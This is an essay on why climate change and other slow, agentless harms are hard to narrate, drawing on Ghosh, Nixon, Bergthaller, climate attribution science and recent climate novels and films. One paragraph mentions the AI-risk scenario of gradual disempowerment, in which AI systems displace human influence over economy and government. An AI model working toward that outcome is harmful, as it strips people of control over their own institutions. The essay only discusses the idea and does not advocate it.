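# Climate fiction, slow violence and the depiction of catastrophe without an agent

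## What makes a disaster without a culprit hard to tell as a story?

An agentless catastrophe is a large harm that no one intends and that many ordinary acts produce together. Climate change is the example novelists and literary critics have argued over most. People burn fuel to heat houses, move goods and get to work. The carbon dioxide collects in the air and warms the planet, and the damage often comes much later and far from the people who burned the fuel. Many writers have tried to make stories out of this, and critics have spent some twenty years asking why it is so difficult.

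### What a plot requires

A conventional plot has someone who acts, an event, a limited place and time, and a consequence that readers can trace back to a choice. A story about a flood can have all of these. For example, a mill owner saves money by leaving a dam unrepaired, the dam bursts one night in March and floods the village below, and years later a survivor's daughter finds the inspection report he had hidden.

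The literary scholar Hannes Bergthaller, in *Climate Change and Un-Narratability* (2017), gives a similar list of what a story needs: a sequence with a beginning and an end, made up of actions that people take for a purpose, each leading to the next. He also borrows a minimal definition from the critic Tzvetan Todorov, for whom a complete plot moves from one state of balance to another through a disturbance. A chain of causes alone is not a story. A deer that smells smoke may connect it with fire, but that connection is not a story. The sequence of a warm Pliocene, a colder Pleistocene and a slightly warmer Holocene is not a story either, because its end does not change how anyone sees its beginning.

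A story about climate change has no natural starting point. Viewed on their own, the last 12,000 years or so look like a calm period that humans have now disturbed. On a graph covering a few million years, the same period is one of several brief warm spells between ice ages, and so looks like a disturbance itself. Bergthaller, who does not doubt the science of warming, argues that the storyteller chooses the time frame according to human interests.

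### A commuter and a flood

Suppose a bookkeeper starts driving to an office in 1984 and keeps up the commute for forty years, in a car that emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In September 2024, several days of intense rain flooded towns across Central Europe. How much of a plot connects her commute to the floods?

She acts, but her aim is to be at her desk by nine, and the flood is no part of it. Her contribution is also tiny. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the warming from carbon dioxide at about 0.45°C for every thousand billion tonnes emitted, so her eighty tonnes account for about 36 trillionths of a degree. Removing the mill owner from his story would save the village, but removing the bookkeeper from hers would make no difference to the rain that anyone could ever measure.

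A commuter's emissions don't give the story a decisive event either. Warming rises roughly in line with the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a tonne from 1984 counts for about as much as a tonne from last week, and no single journey caused the damage or pushed it past a limit. According to Forster and colleagues, human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C a decade, or less than 0.03°C a year, which is too little for anyone to feel.

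Place and time are no easier to limit. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so the bookkeeper's exhaust belongs to no one region. Its effects are also delayed, and some of the people it will affect are not yet born. When Forster and colleagues calculate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before passing a given temperature, they have to allow for warming that past emissions may not yet have produced. Sea level responds even more slowly, because deep water takes a long time to warm and ice sheets take a long time to melt. It rose by about 23 centimetres between 1901 and 2025, and the rate has roughly doubled, from 1.7 millimetres a year in 1976–1995 to 3.7 in 2006–2025.

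Science offers some help with the remaining element, a consequence that readers can trace to a choice, but in a form that is awkward for a story. World Weather Attribution, an international group of climate scientists, analysed the Central European rain soon after it fell. It found that climate change had roughly doubled the likelihood of such a downpour and made this one at least 7% heavier, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Researchers calculate such figures from weather records and from climate models run with and without human emissions. The results describe a change in likelihood or intensity, so they can't give a plain yes to the question of whether climate change caused the rain.

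The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* (2025) illustrates the method with temperatures at Heathrow airport. The hottest day of the year there passed 35°C once in the 32 years from 1960 to 1991, and in six of the next 33 years. A statistical model fitted to the readings, on the assumption that the planet's overall warming explains the trend, gives a 4.5% chance of such a day in 1975 and a 41.5% chance in 2025. The society adds two cautions that news reports tend to omit: a very rare event that has become twice as likely is still very rare, and the estimates have wide margins of error because there are few records of rare events.

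For a novelist, "twice as likely" is a strange sort of cause, because it means that about half of all such downpours in the present climate would not have happened without the warming, but no one can say whether this downpour is one of them. The figure for intensity is more useful, since it concerns the water that actually fell. An extra 7% of rain might carry a river over a particular wall and into a particular kitchen. Bergthaller's remark that no single weather event can be unambiguously attributed to climate change is right about likelihood, but it gives too little weight to findings about intensity.

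Even so, warming is only one of several causes. When floods struck southern Africa in January 2026, the natural Pacific cooling known as La Niña had made the extreme rain about five times more likely and some 22% more intense, according to Carbon Brief's *Climate change and La Niña made devastating southern African floods more intense* (2026). Local decisions matter too. In Central Europe, early forecasts gave many cities time to prepare, and better flood defences protected some residents, though the damage still came to an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion. A survivor who looked for a culprit, as the daughter did in the mill story, would find a shift in the odds, to which a very large number of people had contributed by doing ordinary things like driving to work, and perhaps also an ocean cycle or a flood wall built too low.

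Philosophers met the same difficulty as a problem about blame. In 2007 Dale Jamieson introduced a series of examples that begins with Jack stealing Jill's bicycle. Jamieson then changes one feature at a time. In one version, a crowd of strangers each take one part of the bicycle. In another, Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up a material that bicycle makers need, so she can never own one. The last version combines the changes. Jack and many people who do not know one another set off a chain of events that prevents many future people on the other side of the world from having bicycles. The lecture outline *Dale Jamieson, Climate Change (=CC), Responsibility, and Justice* concludes that some people have still harmed others, but it is hard to say who harmed whom, or by what steps, so the idea of blame hardly applies. The last version is much harder to dramatise than the theft, although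 it involves the same loss for many more people.

Bergthaller begins by observing that people still tell stories about climate all the time, with heroes, victims and wicked corporations. A writer can tell the bookkeeper's story and can also tell the story of the planet since 1800, but the connection between them is missing. Bergthaller takes this point from the narrative theorist H. Porter Abbott, who made it about evolution. Billions of tiny stories of animals living and dying add up to the origin of species, yet no story leads from one level to the other. A climate novel has to invent that connection or distract the reader from its absence.

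### Too improbable, or too slow

Writing about climate change poses at least two difficulties that are nearly opposites, though critics often treat them as one.

One difficulty concerns sudden disasters. In *The Great Derangement* (2016), the novelist Amitav Ghosh argues that hundred-year storms and freak tornadoes "simply feel too improbable for the novel". He means the realist novel, which presents everyday life as probable and continuous. If a tornado kills the husband in a quiet book about a marriage, readers find his death contrived.

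A disaster without a culprit is also hard to tell as a story when it happens too gradually to notice. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon uses the term "slow violence" for harm that is gradual, delayed and dispersed, and so is seldom seen as violence. He writes of disasters that "star nobody" and asks how anyone could make them gripping enough to move the public.

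A tornado is easy to see, with a date, a path and witnesses. It works well in disaster films and is awkward only in fiction that promises readers probable events. Slow harm is easy to believe, since anyone will accept that a field gets a little saltier each year, but readers lose interest in it, as do newspapers and governments. The two problems therefore need different remedies. A writer who wants to use the tornado has to change what readers consider likely, or move to a genre where likelihood matters less. A writer who wants to use the salt needs a way to compress time or mark its passing, and adding storms to the book doesn't provide one.

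The characters in Amitav Ghosh's novel *Gun Island* (2019) travel from fire to flood. In an interview about the book, Orion Magazine's *Amitav Ghosh on Literature and Climate Coincidence*, he also spoke of a "scalar challenge" and of having to work in "huge durations of time". The interviewer sometimes found the number of extraordinary moments in the novel overwhelming.

The Heathrow record shows both difficulties. In 1975 a day above 35°C would have been so rare that a novelist might have hesitated to use one. By 2025 the chance of one in any summer was close to even. That rise is the slow process, and no one at the airport could have watched it happen. The record also suggests that Ghosh's problem ought to ease as extremes become common and stop looking contrived, but that Nixon's will get no easier, and may get harder if people grow used to the heat.

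Two other thinkers often cited in these debates focus on scale. In *Hyperobjects* (2013), the philosopher Timothy Morton uses the word hyperobject for a thing so spread out in time and space that people meet only local pieces of it, as when they feel the rain but never global warming itself. In *The climate of history* (2009), the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that humanity has become a geological agent, a physical force that alters the planet, but only "historically and collectively", so no individual is one.

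### Climate fiction

Climate fiction, or "cli-fi", covers novels, stories, films and series in any genre in which human-caused climate change matters to the plot or setting. It is sometimes called a branch of science fiction, but *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) prefers to treat it as a category that cuts across genres, since writers have produced examples in almost all of them. Most commentators count J. G. Ballard's *The Drowned World* (1962) as an early example because the ice caps melt and the seas rise. However, World Wide Words, a website on the English language, points out that Ballard blamed solar flares, so the novel is a forerunner under a definition that requires human-caused change.

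Dan Bloom, a journalist and campaigner living in Taiwan, coined the short form "cli-fi", but sources disagree on the year. Merriam-Webster's *New Adventures in 'Cli-Fi'* gives 2007, and Schneider-Mayerson gives 2011. The later date cannot be right, because Scott Thill had already used the term in a *Wired* article in December 2010. Bloom told Forthomme (2014), in *A Chat with the Man Who Dreamt Up Cli Fi*, that it did not catch on until the American broadcaster NPR ran a story about it in 2013. He wanted the term to serve a cause, and said he was looking for a climate equivalent of *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's 1957 novel about the aftermath of nuclear war, that would shock people into awareness.

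SF Encyclopedia's *Cli-Fi* refuses to discuss the term "cli-fi" at length, on the grounds that it "lacks any analytical point" and that outsiders invented it to save respectable novels from being called science fiction. In a 2016 essay excerpted in e-flux Conversations' *Where's the fiction about climate change?*, Ghosh makes the opposite complaint, that merely mentioning climate change is often enough to get a serious novel classed as science fiction, as if the subject were on a level with extraterrestrials.

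So much climate fiction may look like science fiction because a story set in the future can skip the slow part of the disaster. A novel set in 2150, for example, can begin after the sea has risen. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed American readers of nineteen works, chosen for their popularity and critical standing, and listed when each one takes place. Only three are set in the present: Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior*, Ian McEwan's *Solar* and Kim Stanley Robinson's *Forty Signs of Rain*. T. C. Boyle's *A Friend of the Earth* moves between the past and the near future, and the other fifteen are set in the near or distant future.

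### Whether "agentless" is the right word

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence have taken up the same problem because one outcome they fear is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. A story about this would have no villain and no single day on which the loss occurred, so climate writers' attempts are an obvious place to look for help.

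Writers disagree about whether climate change itself is agentless. Bergthaller thinks it is, or nearly so, because no single controlling body made the decisions that caused it and none has the power or knowledge to stop it. *Laughing in the face of danger* (Hiscott, 2022), a review in a physicists' magazine, suggests otherwise. It discusses *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satirical film in which a comet stands in for climate change, and notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because climate change, unlike the comet, is a by-product of people making money.

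Both can be right about the facts. No one set out to warm the planet, and no one could have done it alone. But "many ordinary acts" suggests acts of similar weight, and about 73% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 came from fossil fuels, which companies find, extract and sell. The people who decided where to drill, or what to tell the public about the results, made choices with far larger effects than the bookkeeper's choice of car or perhaps bus route. A novelist who follows those people can have a culprit.

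## Can the realist novel hold climate change?

Ghosh's complaint that freak storms feel too improbable for the novel grew out of his own failure to use one in his fiction. On 17 March 1978, he was a master's student in Delhi, working in a library, when a hailstorm broke, which was very unusual for the season. He left earlier than planned, visited a friend, and then started home by a road he rarely took. A grey tube dropped out of a cloud and came towards him. The crowd sheltering by a glass-fronted doorway had no room for him, so he ran round the building and crouched on a small balcony while bicycles, lampposts and whole tea stalls flew past. When he climbed out, the doorway was wrecked and the glass had wounded many of the people there.

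The next day's *Times of India* reported 30 dead and 700 hurt. Its reporters had no word for the storm and called it a cyclone and a "funnel-shaped whirlwind". The word "tornado" appeared only the day after. Meteorologists estimated that it was about 50 metres wide and had covered some five kilometres in two or three minutes. It was Delhi's first recorded tornado. Ghosh kept the cuttings for decades and tried repeatedly to work them into a novel, but failed. He writes in *The Great Derangement* that if he met such a scene in someone else's book, he would probably take it for "a contrivance of last resort".

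### How storms became implausible in fiction

Ghosh's explanation is historical. Older storytellers did not share this scruple, and *The Arabian Nights*, *The Decameron* and the Chinese *Journey to the West* move from one marvel to the next. The modern novel, which Ghosh calls the twin of probability, arose among middle-class people who had come to expect a regular life, at about the time when officials and scientists were learning to describe the world by probabilities.

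He takes the mechanism from the critic Franco Moretti. Novelists packed their books with what Moretti calls "fillers", everyday details of houses, manners and visits that appear whether or not anything notable happens. Fillers put ordinary life in the foreground and the unheard-of event in the background. Ghosh's test case is Bankim Chandra Chatterjee, who set out in the 1860s to write European-style realist fiction in Bengal. In an 1871 essay, Chatterjee attacked writers who followed the old Sanskrit models and asked for sketches of character and pictures of Bengali life. He also criticized a poet for describing raging winds that the story didn't need. Geologists were making a similar turn. Charles Lyell taught that slow, steady processes had shaped the Earth, and he treated belief in sudden catastrophes as a relic of primitive thinking.

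Novelists still needed unlikely events, so they hid them. The plot of *Madame Bovary* depends on a chance meeting at the opera with the man who will become Emma's lover, and readers accept it because Flaubert has surrounded it with so much ordinary provincial life. Such surroundings can hide only so much. Ghosh observes that even an unexpected meeting with a childhood friend can look wildly unlikely in a novel, and a character who walks down a road just as an unheard-of storm reaches it is far more improbable. An author who insists on the storm risks being banished to the "generic outhouses", which people once called Gothic, romance or melodrama and now call fantasy, horror and science fiction. Ghosh doesn't see magical realism as a solution either, because a reader who takes the storm as magic misses the fact that such storms are really happening.

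### The odds of a storm

Some arithmetic helps to show how much of this depends on real improbability. Take a coast where a severe storm has a 1% chance of striking in any given year, the sort that people call a hundred-year storm. The chance that someone who lives there for seventy years never sees one is 0.99 multiplied by itself seventy times, which is about 49.5%. The chance of at least one storm is therefore just over 50%. If warming raises the yearly chance to 4%, the same sum with 0.96 leaves only a 6% chance of escaping, so the chance of at least one storm is about 94%. (Both sums assume that the yearly chance stays fixed and that one year's weather does not affect the next.)

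Even without warming, a hundred-year storm was never very improbable over a lifetime. It looks improbable because many realist novels cover a short time. In a novel that spans one year, the chance of the storm is 1% on the safer coast and 4% on the more dangerous one, so it comes as a surprise on either. In a family saga that spans seventy years on the more dangerous coast, leaving the storm out is more contrived than including it.

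The Delhi tornado is a much harder case, because the novelist needs both a tornado and a character underneath it. It swept a strip 50 metres wide and five kilometres long, or a quarter of a square kilometre, and Delhi covers nearly 1,500 square kilometres. Even on that afternoon, a person placed at random in Delhi had only about one chance in 6,000 of being in its path. A heatwave or a big flood poses far less of this difficulty, because it reaches whole districts at once and a character can be caught in it without taking an unusual road home. Ghosh says that, as far as he knows, climate change played no part in the tornado. He drew a general theory from an event that is harder to use in fiction than most of the events he applies it to.

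His defence is that probability works differently inside a novel, which is why people say of some real events that no one would believe them in fiction. If he is right, weather records can't be used to refute him. Readers judge a storm partly by the other novels they have read and partly by its place in the plot. They accept a hurricane on the first page as a premise but feel cheated if one drowns the blackmailer on page 300, however often hurricanes occur in a year.

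But this defence turns a claim about the climate into a claim about readers' habits, which can change. Ghosh's evidence for the habit is mostly his own reaction to a scene he imagined. He had also already put a disaster in a novel, *The Hungry Tide* (2004), in which a cyclone sends a wave into the Sundarbans, the mangrove forest of the Bengal delta, and kills one of the main characters. Ghosh found the scene extraordinarily difficult to write, but the novel was still regarded as serious fiction.

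### Place, character and empire

Ghosh's case rests on more than improbable weather. He also points out that a realist novelist usually marks off a setting and a period and leaves out the rest of the world. The critic McKenzie Wark (2017) explains in *On the Obsolescence of the Bourgeois Novel in the Anthropocene* how Ghosh connects this with a habit in science and planning, where people also cut a problem down to a manageable piece and treat everything outside it as steady. But carbon dioxide and storms cross the boundaries that novelists and planners draw.

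Ghosh's most vivid example is an air force base in the Nicobar Islands, which he visited after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. The planners had put the aircraft and machinery well back from the water and the housing beside the beach, with higher-ranking officers closer to the sea. The wave hit the commander's house first. Ghosh sees in this layout the same trust in a regular world that he finds in the novel. Building there did require someone to assume that the sea would stay in place, though a liking for sea views might explain most of the layout.

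Ghosh also objects to John Updike's description of the novel as an "individual moral adventure". Updike used the phrase in a review of *Cities of Salt*, Abdul Rahman Munif's 1984 novel about the arrival of the oil industry in an Arabian desert community. On this view, a book about what happens to a whole community is hardly a novel. In an interview with Paulson (2017), *Where's the Great "Climate Change Novel"?*, Ghosh granted that Updike had correctly described his own work and that of most living novelists. But he said that *Moby-Dick*, *Les Misérables* and *The Grapes of Wrath* are about collective predicaments, and he linked the narrower idea to the free-market economics of the 1980s.

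This gives the same failing two different dates. If it began with Flaubert and Lyell, it is close to the foundations of the realist novel, and writers may have to leave the form to escape it. If it began in the late 1980s, it is a fashion, and a novelist can go back to Steinbeck for a model. Ghosh's own examples support the later date, at least for the part of his argument about individuals.

The historical half of the book is about empire. Burma produced oil early, and Indian builders quickly adopted and improved the steam engine, but colonial rule held these industries back while Britain's grew. Ghosh therefore suggests that imperialism delayed the climate crisis, because Asian economies would otherwise have burned far more fuel far sooner. In *Climate Stories*, the literary scholar Ursula Heise admires this essay more than the one on fiction but doubts its conclusion. The world had about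 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 2.55 billion in 1950, compared with more than 7 billion in 2014, so earlier industry in Asia might not have emitted enough to cause a crisis of today's size. Independent countries might also have found other sources of energy.

The Burmese example is useful to a novelist regardless of who is right about the dates. It has officials who made decisions and people who were harmed by them, and it needs no freak weather, but it does need a setting bigger than one town or nation. In *Sea of Poppies* (2008), Ghosh had already written a similar story about the trade in another commodity, opium, set in the period before the First Opium War.

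### Is the argument circular?

Heise asks why anyone should mind whether the mainstream novel deals with climate change if science fiction does it well. The logical worry behind the question is that if critics classify every novel with extreme weather as science fiction, serious fiction will contain none only because of how they sorted the books.

Ghosh leaves science fiction out because, following the novelist Margaret Atwood, he takes it to be about imagined worlds apart from the everyday one, whereas climate change is happening here and now. A physicist and science fiction writer who reviewed the book for Strange Horizons called this reading "stupendously literal", since writers have always used invented worlds to examine their own. Heise adds that the genre never accepted the limits Ghosh complains of. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), for instance, covers two billion years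 and eighteen human species.

Ghosh made a better case to Paulson. He said that many books and films show New York drowning in the future, but that he knew of no story in which Hurricane Sandy, which flooded the city in 2012, plays a part. He worried that setting the disaster in the future lets people avoid the one around them. The worry is fair, but he was wrong about Sandy. Ben Lerner's *10:04* (2014), which The New York Review of Books offers as a counter-example to Ghosh's picture of recent fiction, ends with the narrator walking through a Manhattan blacked out by the hurricane. Nathaniel Rich's *Odds Against Tomorrow*, a novel about a flooded New York, was already in proof when Sandy arrived, and by Heise's account it needed only minor changes.

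One way out of the circle is to ignore the labels and look at realist novels that everyone counts as serious, which contain plenty of extreme weather. Sarah Dimick, in Edge Effects' *The Rise of the Climate Change Novel*, points to the drought in *The Grapes of Wrath* and the hurricane in Zora Neale Hurston's *Their Eyes Were Watching God*. The New York Review of Books mentions the storms and floods in Charlotte Brontë's *Villette* and George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*.

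*The Mill on the Floss* gives Ghosh's argument some support, however. It ends with a flood that drowns the heroine and her brother, and in 1866 Henry James complained that nothing had prepared the reader for it. Eliot nevertheless kept her place in serious fiction. This suggests a weaker and more believable thesis than Ghosh's, that realist novelists can use a disaster but have to prepare for it with unusual care.

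Dimick also objects that much of climate change is not spectacular. Lake ice melts a little early, or an insect turns up farther north than it used to. A novelist could put such details in the fillers. Ghosh's theory explains why a tornado is awkward in a novel about a marriage, but not why a novelist would leave out the early thaw. The reason may be that it is dull, which is the difficulty Nixon described.

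### How many climate novels there were

Ghosh's evidence for a shortage was informal. He invited readers to look through journals such as the *London Review of Books*, where climate change came up almost entirely in connection with non-fiction. Yet a year before his book appeared, Adam Trexler's *Anthropocene Fictions* (2015) had surveyed some 150 novels on the subject. Heise suspects that the editors who chose what to review were the ones who lacked imagination. Ghosh concedes some exceptions, and to Paulson he named Ian McEwan's *Solar* and Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior*, which he called wonderful. He still thought that most literary fiction was carrying on as it had twenty or thirty years before. Trexler's survey does not settle that point, because 150 novels over several decades are a tiny share of what publishers put out.

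Mark Bould, a scholar of science fiction, rejects this way of counting. In *The Anthropocene Unconscious* (2021) he argues that all fiction of the period is about climate change in some way, whether or not its authors knew it, and he dismisses as "nonsense" Ghosh's prediction that future readers will search our art in vain. Sperling (2022), in *Ride or Die?*, describes Bould's reading of Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park*. The Bertram family's estate depends on plantations in Antigua. When Fanny Price asks about slavery, she gets only silence, and Bould connects that silence with the plantation system that helped to start the Anthropocene, the proposed age in which humans change the Earth on a geological scale. He is just as interested in the *Sharknado* films, in which tornadoes full of sharks hit cities and the words "climate change" come up once in five films.

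A climate-fiction author who reviewed Bould for Strange Horizons sympathised with the book but thought it "profoundly wrong", because so many novels and films really are indifferent to the climate. That seems right. If *Mansfield Park* counts as climate fiction, every novel does, and the category no longer distinguishes Austen from Kingsolver. Bould shows critics how to notice what novelists leave unsaid, but Ghosh wanted to know why novelists do this. According to The Arts Desk's *Mark Bould*, even Bould allows that the charge is partly justified for serious literary fiction.

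In reply to the suggestion that he was scolding other writers, Ghosh told Paulson that the book was an inquiry into his own limitations. This is hard to reconcile with its later pages. The New York Review of Books points out that he expects future generations to find artists and writers as culpable as politicians there. His practical advice is more modest. He said that novelists should write about the changed reality in front of them rather than "climate change", because it dissolves into an abstraction.

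### *Gun Island*

His own attempt was *Gun Island* (2019). Deen, a rare-book dealer who grew up in Kolkata and lives in Brooklyn, visits a shrine in the Sundarbans linked to the legend of a merchant who fled the goddess of snakes. A cobra bites the young man with him. The trail then leads Deen through Los Angeles during a wildfire and on to Venice, and the book ends with a boat of migrants in the Mediterranean.

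Ghosh piles up the coincidences openly and lets the characters argue about them. Deen looks for rational explanations, while his friend Cinta, an Italian historian, sees no need for any. The legend belongs to the seventeenth century, another time of disturbed climate, and to the kind of storytelling Chatterjee had wanted to replace. The novel thus applies the theory fairly directly. It also ran into the trouble the theory predicts, as the reaction of Orion Magazine's interviewer showed. A defender can blame that reaction on two centuries of realist habit, while a detractor can say the novel simply has too many coincidences.

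### Films and novels in 2025 and 2026

Films are easier to count than novels because awards supply a short list. Good Energy, an American consultancy that promotes climate stories, developed the Climate Reality Check with a research group at Colby College. A film passes if climate change exists in its story and at least one character knows it. Michigan Public reported that only films set on Earth in the present or future are eligible. This excludes *Killers of the Flower Moon*, a historical film in which the dangers of fossil fuels are a major theme.

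Among eligible Oscar nominees, the pass rate was 23% in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, according to mxdwn (2026). Five of sixteen films passed in 2026, and Ethos' *Hollywood Is Finally Facing the Climate Crisis Head-On* (2026) lists them as *Arco*, *Bugonia*, *Jurassic World Rebirth*, *The Lost Bus* and *Sirāt*. In 2025 the only film to pass was the animated *The Wild Robot*, according to Grist. With so few films, one film changes the rate by six points or more, so three years of results do not show a trend.

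A larger sample gives a lower figure. Rice University's *New study reveals climate change's limited presence in popular films* describes an analysis of 250 of the most popular films from 2013 to 2022, of which 12.8% depicted climate change and 19.2% showed other environmental problems such as pollution or extinction. None of these counts measures how much climate change matters to a story, so a dinosaur sequel can pass the Climate Reality Check without being about the climate in a way that would satisfy Ghosh.

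Climate Spring, a company that also advises on film and television, backs the Climate Fiction Prize, a £10,000 award for novels written in English. Abi Daré's *And So I Roar*, set in Nigeria, won the first prize in May 2025. Helen Phillips's *Hum*, about a mother trying to stay close to her children in an overheated near future, won in May 2026. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Climate Fiction Prize* (2026) classes Daré's book as a non-genre work and Phillips's as one of direct interest to science fiction readers, so the judges, at least, don't seem to mind whether a novel counts as science fiction. The prize received about 50 entries in 2026, twice as many as in its first year, though a new prize would probably attract more entries in its second year anyway.

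General literary prizes now recognise climate fiction too. Prospect (2026) lists Megha Majumdar's *A Guardian and a Thief* and Charlotte McConaghy's *Wild Dark Shore* among the contenders for the 2026 Women's Prize. Maria Reva's *Endling*, about a Ukrainian scientist trying to save a species of snail, was longlisted for the Booker. A novelist can now write about the climate and still be taken seriously, whether or not that was true in 2016. Ghosh's complaint that climate fiction tends to be set in the future holds up better, since Majumdar's Kolkata and the world of *Hum* are both a few years ahead of the present.

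The novelist Claire Vaye Watkins thinks this is changing too, and that climate fiction may be moving from science fiction to realism. Her first novel, *Gold Fame Citrus*, imagined a California that had run out of water. Her new one, *Yellow Pine*, is named after a real solar power plant in the Mojave Desert and is set shortly after the pandemic. Prospect's critic, however, admits to putting off some of these books, and asks who would want an eco-disaster novel when the same things are in the headlines. The critic was tired of hearing about such weather, whereas Ghosh had expected readers to find it too unlikely to believe.

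## How do writers make slow violence visible?

Nixon is concerned with harm that seldom makes the headlines. He defines slow violence as gradual, delayed and "out of sight". His examples include toxic waste, deforestation, acidifying oceans, the chemical and radioactive remains of wars, and climate change.

Nixon's idea has a predecessor in "structural violence", a term the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung used in 1969 for harm that comes from the way a society is organised, such as the early deaths of people who can't afford a doctor. Nixon found this concept too static and wanted a term that drew attention to the long delay between an act and the harm it causes. By the time people fall ill, the war may be officially over or the company may have changed its name.

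### A memo about toxic waste

Nixon opens his book with a World Bank memo of 12 December 1991 that carries the name of Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist (Nixon wrongly calls him its president). The memo proposes that the bank encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries, and it calls the logic of dumping waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (1991), as the leaked text is titled, prices ill health in a common way, by the earnings that people lose through sickness and death. Suppose a factory's fumes make a thousand neighbours each lose a year's work. Where the average wage is $30,000, the loss is $30 million. Where it is $300, the loss is $300,000, so by this measure the world gains $29.7 million if the factory moves from the first place to the second.

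Nixon argues that the plan disregards the political voice of the Africans who would receive the waste, the long-term casualties among them and their own environmental concerns. He says that anyone would recognise a proposal to invade Africa with weapons of mass destruction as violent, but that this plan has the calm tone of ordinary management.

The memo's history is more complicated than he allows. According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), a young economist named Lant Pritchett wrote it and Summers signed it. Pritchett was criticising a draft report that claimed free trade was bound to help the environment in developing countries. He says he meant the passage on waste as an "ironic aside" in seven pages of comments. Someone then put the memo's heading on that passage alone and leaked it, and Pritchett calls the result a forgery. But in February 1992 Summers told The Harvard Crimson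 that he had written the memo himself, "using irony". He later called its basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

So the memo is poor evidence that the World Bank planned to export poison, but it is a fair example of a calculation in which the poor count for little because they earn little. Nixon worries that slow violence usually lacks a central figure, and the memo lets him begin his book with a named man, a date and a leaked document.

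### Why the harm escapes notice

News organisations want events, preferably with pictures, and a slow rise in river toxins offers neither. Nixon thinks the burning towers of September 2001 shaped the American idea of a threat so strongly that they set back public concern about climate change by years. Politicians also have reason to delay, because a law that prevents cancers thirty years from now gives them nothing to show at the next election, whereas a tax rebate can reach voters before then. The people who suffer most are often poor and live far from the newspapers and parliaments that might help them. Scientists seldom study these places for long, and when residents complain, companies with money at stake may pay for research that casts doubt on their reports.

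The usual ways of counting the dead also leave out slow harm. In 2003 a *New York Times* editorial said that the United States had killed or helped to kill at least 1.5 million people in Vietnam "during our dozen years there". Rob Nixon objects to that phrase because it leaves out the people who fell ill and died after the war, and the children born with damage decades later. American forces had sprayed the country with Agent Orange, a weedkiller contaminated with dioxin, which builds up in the fat of ducks and fish and so reaches the people who eat them. A 2002 study found that dioxin levels in the blood of Bien Hoa residents were 135 times as high as in Hanoi, far north of the spraying.

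### A silent town and a bent back

Nixon uses "writer-activists" for people who write about slow harm to a community and also campaign against it. Some started movements and others joined existing ones. Many were the first in their families to go to college, and he thinks this made them good go-betweens because they remembered poverty and could also get published. Their task is to show slow harm through something readers can picture. Nixon likes the word "apprehend" for this because it covers perceiving a threat, dreading it and stopping it.

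Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, faced this problem in *Silent Spring* (1962), her book about pesticides, at a time when few people saw their danger. A year earlier, Frantz Fanon, the theorist of anticolonial revolt, had approvingly likened getting rid of the colonisers' church to using a spray gun full of DDT. Carson opened with "A Fable for Tomorrow", about a prosperous American town where the birds have gone, the hens brood but no chicks hatch, and the apple trees blossom without bees.

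The town in Carson's fable was invented, but as Nixon explains, each of its misfortunes had happened somewhere in America, and Carson moved them all to one place. Scattered across a continent, each was too small to make the news. She also made an absence noticeable by describing a morning without birdsong, which readers can imagine even though they can't see DDT building up in a robin. The fable was controversial because no single town had suffered so much.

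In December 1984, methyl isocyanate and other toxic gases leaked from Union Carbide's pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. Estimates of the immediate deaths range from 4,000 to 15,000, and by some counts 100,000 residents were still ill 25 years later. Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* (2007) is set in an invented city, Khaufpur, some twenty years after a similar disaster. The narrator, now nineteen, lost his parents to it. The poison twisted his spine when he was six, and he has walked on all fours ever since. He calls himself Animal.

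Little of Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* is about the chemical disaster itself. The survivors are still trying to get the company's American bosses into an Indian court, and thirteen judges have come and gone. Every monsoon washes abandoned chemicals into the wells and poisons people again. Sinha can keep all this before the reader without explaining groundwater or company law, because the narrator, Animal, has a back bent by the poison and appears in every scene. When Animal carries a sick child, he looks like a beast of burden, and Rob Nixon interprets his load as the burden a foreign company left on the city.

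Sinha avoids making Animal a saint by borrowing from the picaresque, a genre that appeared in Spain in the 1550s, in which a poor rogue tells how he scrapes a living among hypocrites. In *Neoliberalism, Slow Violence, and the Environmental Picaresque*, an article he later reworked as a chapter of his book, Nixon credits Sinha with inventing an environmental version. Animal is foul-mouthed, keeps his distance from the activists and worries more about his virginity than about the water, so readers get jokes and desire instead of the lecture a more earnest novel would have given them.

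Bhopal is an easier subject than most, though, because the disaster began on a known night at a known company's factory. Sinha could start with that event and follow it into a process, while a climate novelist has no such event to start from. Even in Bhopal the culprit was hard to hold accountable, because Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001 and disclaimed responsibility for Union Carbide's actions, a complication Sinha left out.

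### Oil in the delta, saplings in the forest

Ken Saro-Wiwa was best known in Nigeria for a television comedy, *Basi and Company*, which 30 million people watched. After one of his sons died in 1992, he gave most of his time to the Ogoni, about half a million people in the Niger Delta. Oil companies and successive governments had taken some $30 billion of oil from under their land, yet the Ogoni had no hospital, electricity or piped water. Spills had ruined fields and streams. Gas flares burned all night, so children had no darkness to sleep in. According to one account that Nixon quotes, Shell-BP had given a village "about ten years of continuous daylight".

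When Saro-Wiwa asked for help, Greenpeace replied that it didn't work in Africa. Amnesty International said it could take up the case only if soldiers were killing people or detaining them without trial. He answered that the Ogoni were "being killed all right, but in an unconventional way". He renamed the harm, calling it a war by ecological means and, in the title of a 1992 book, genocide. He also combined the language of minority rights with that of environmental protection, so that organisations used to dealing with one or the other could recognise the case as theirs. Greenpeace and Amnesty both later supported him.

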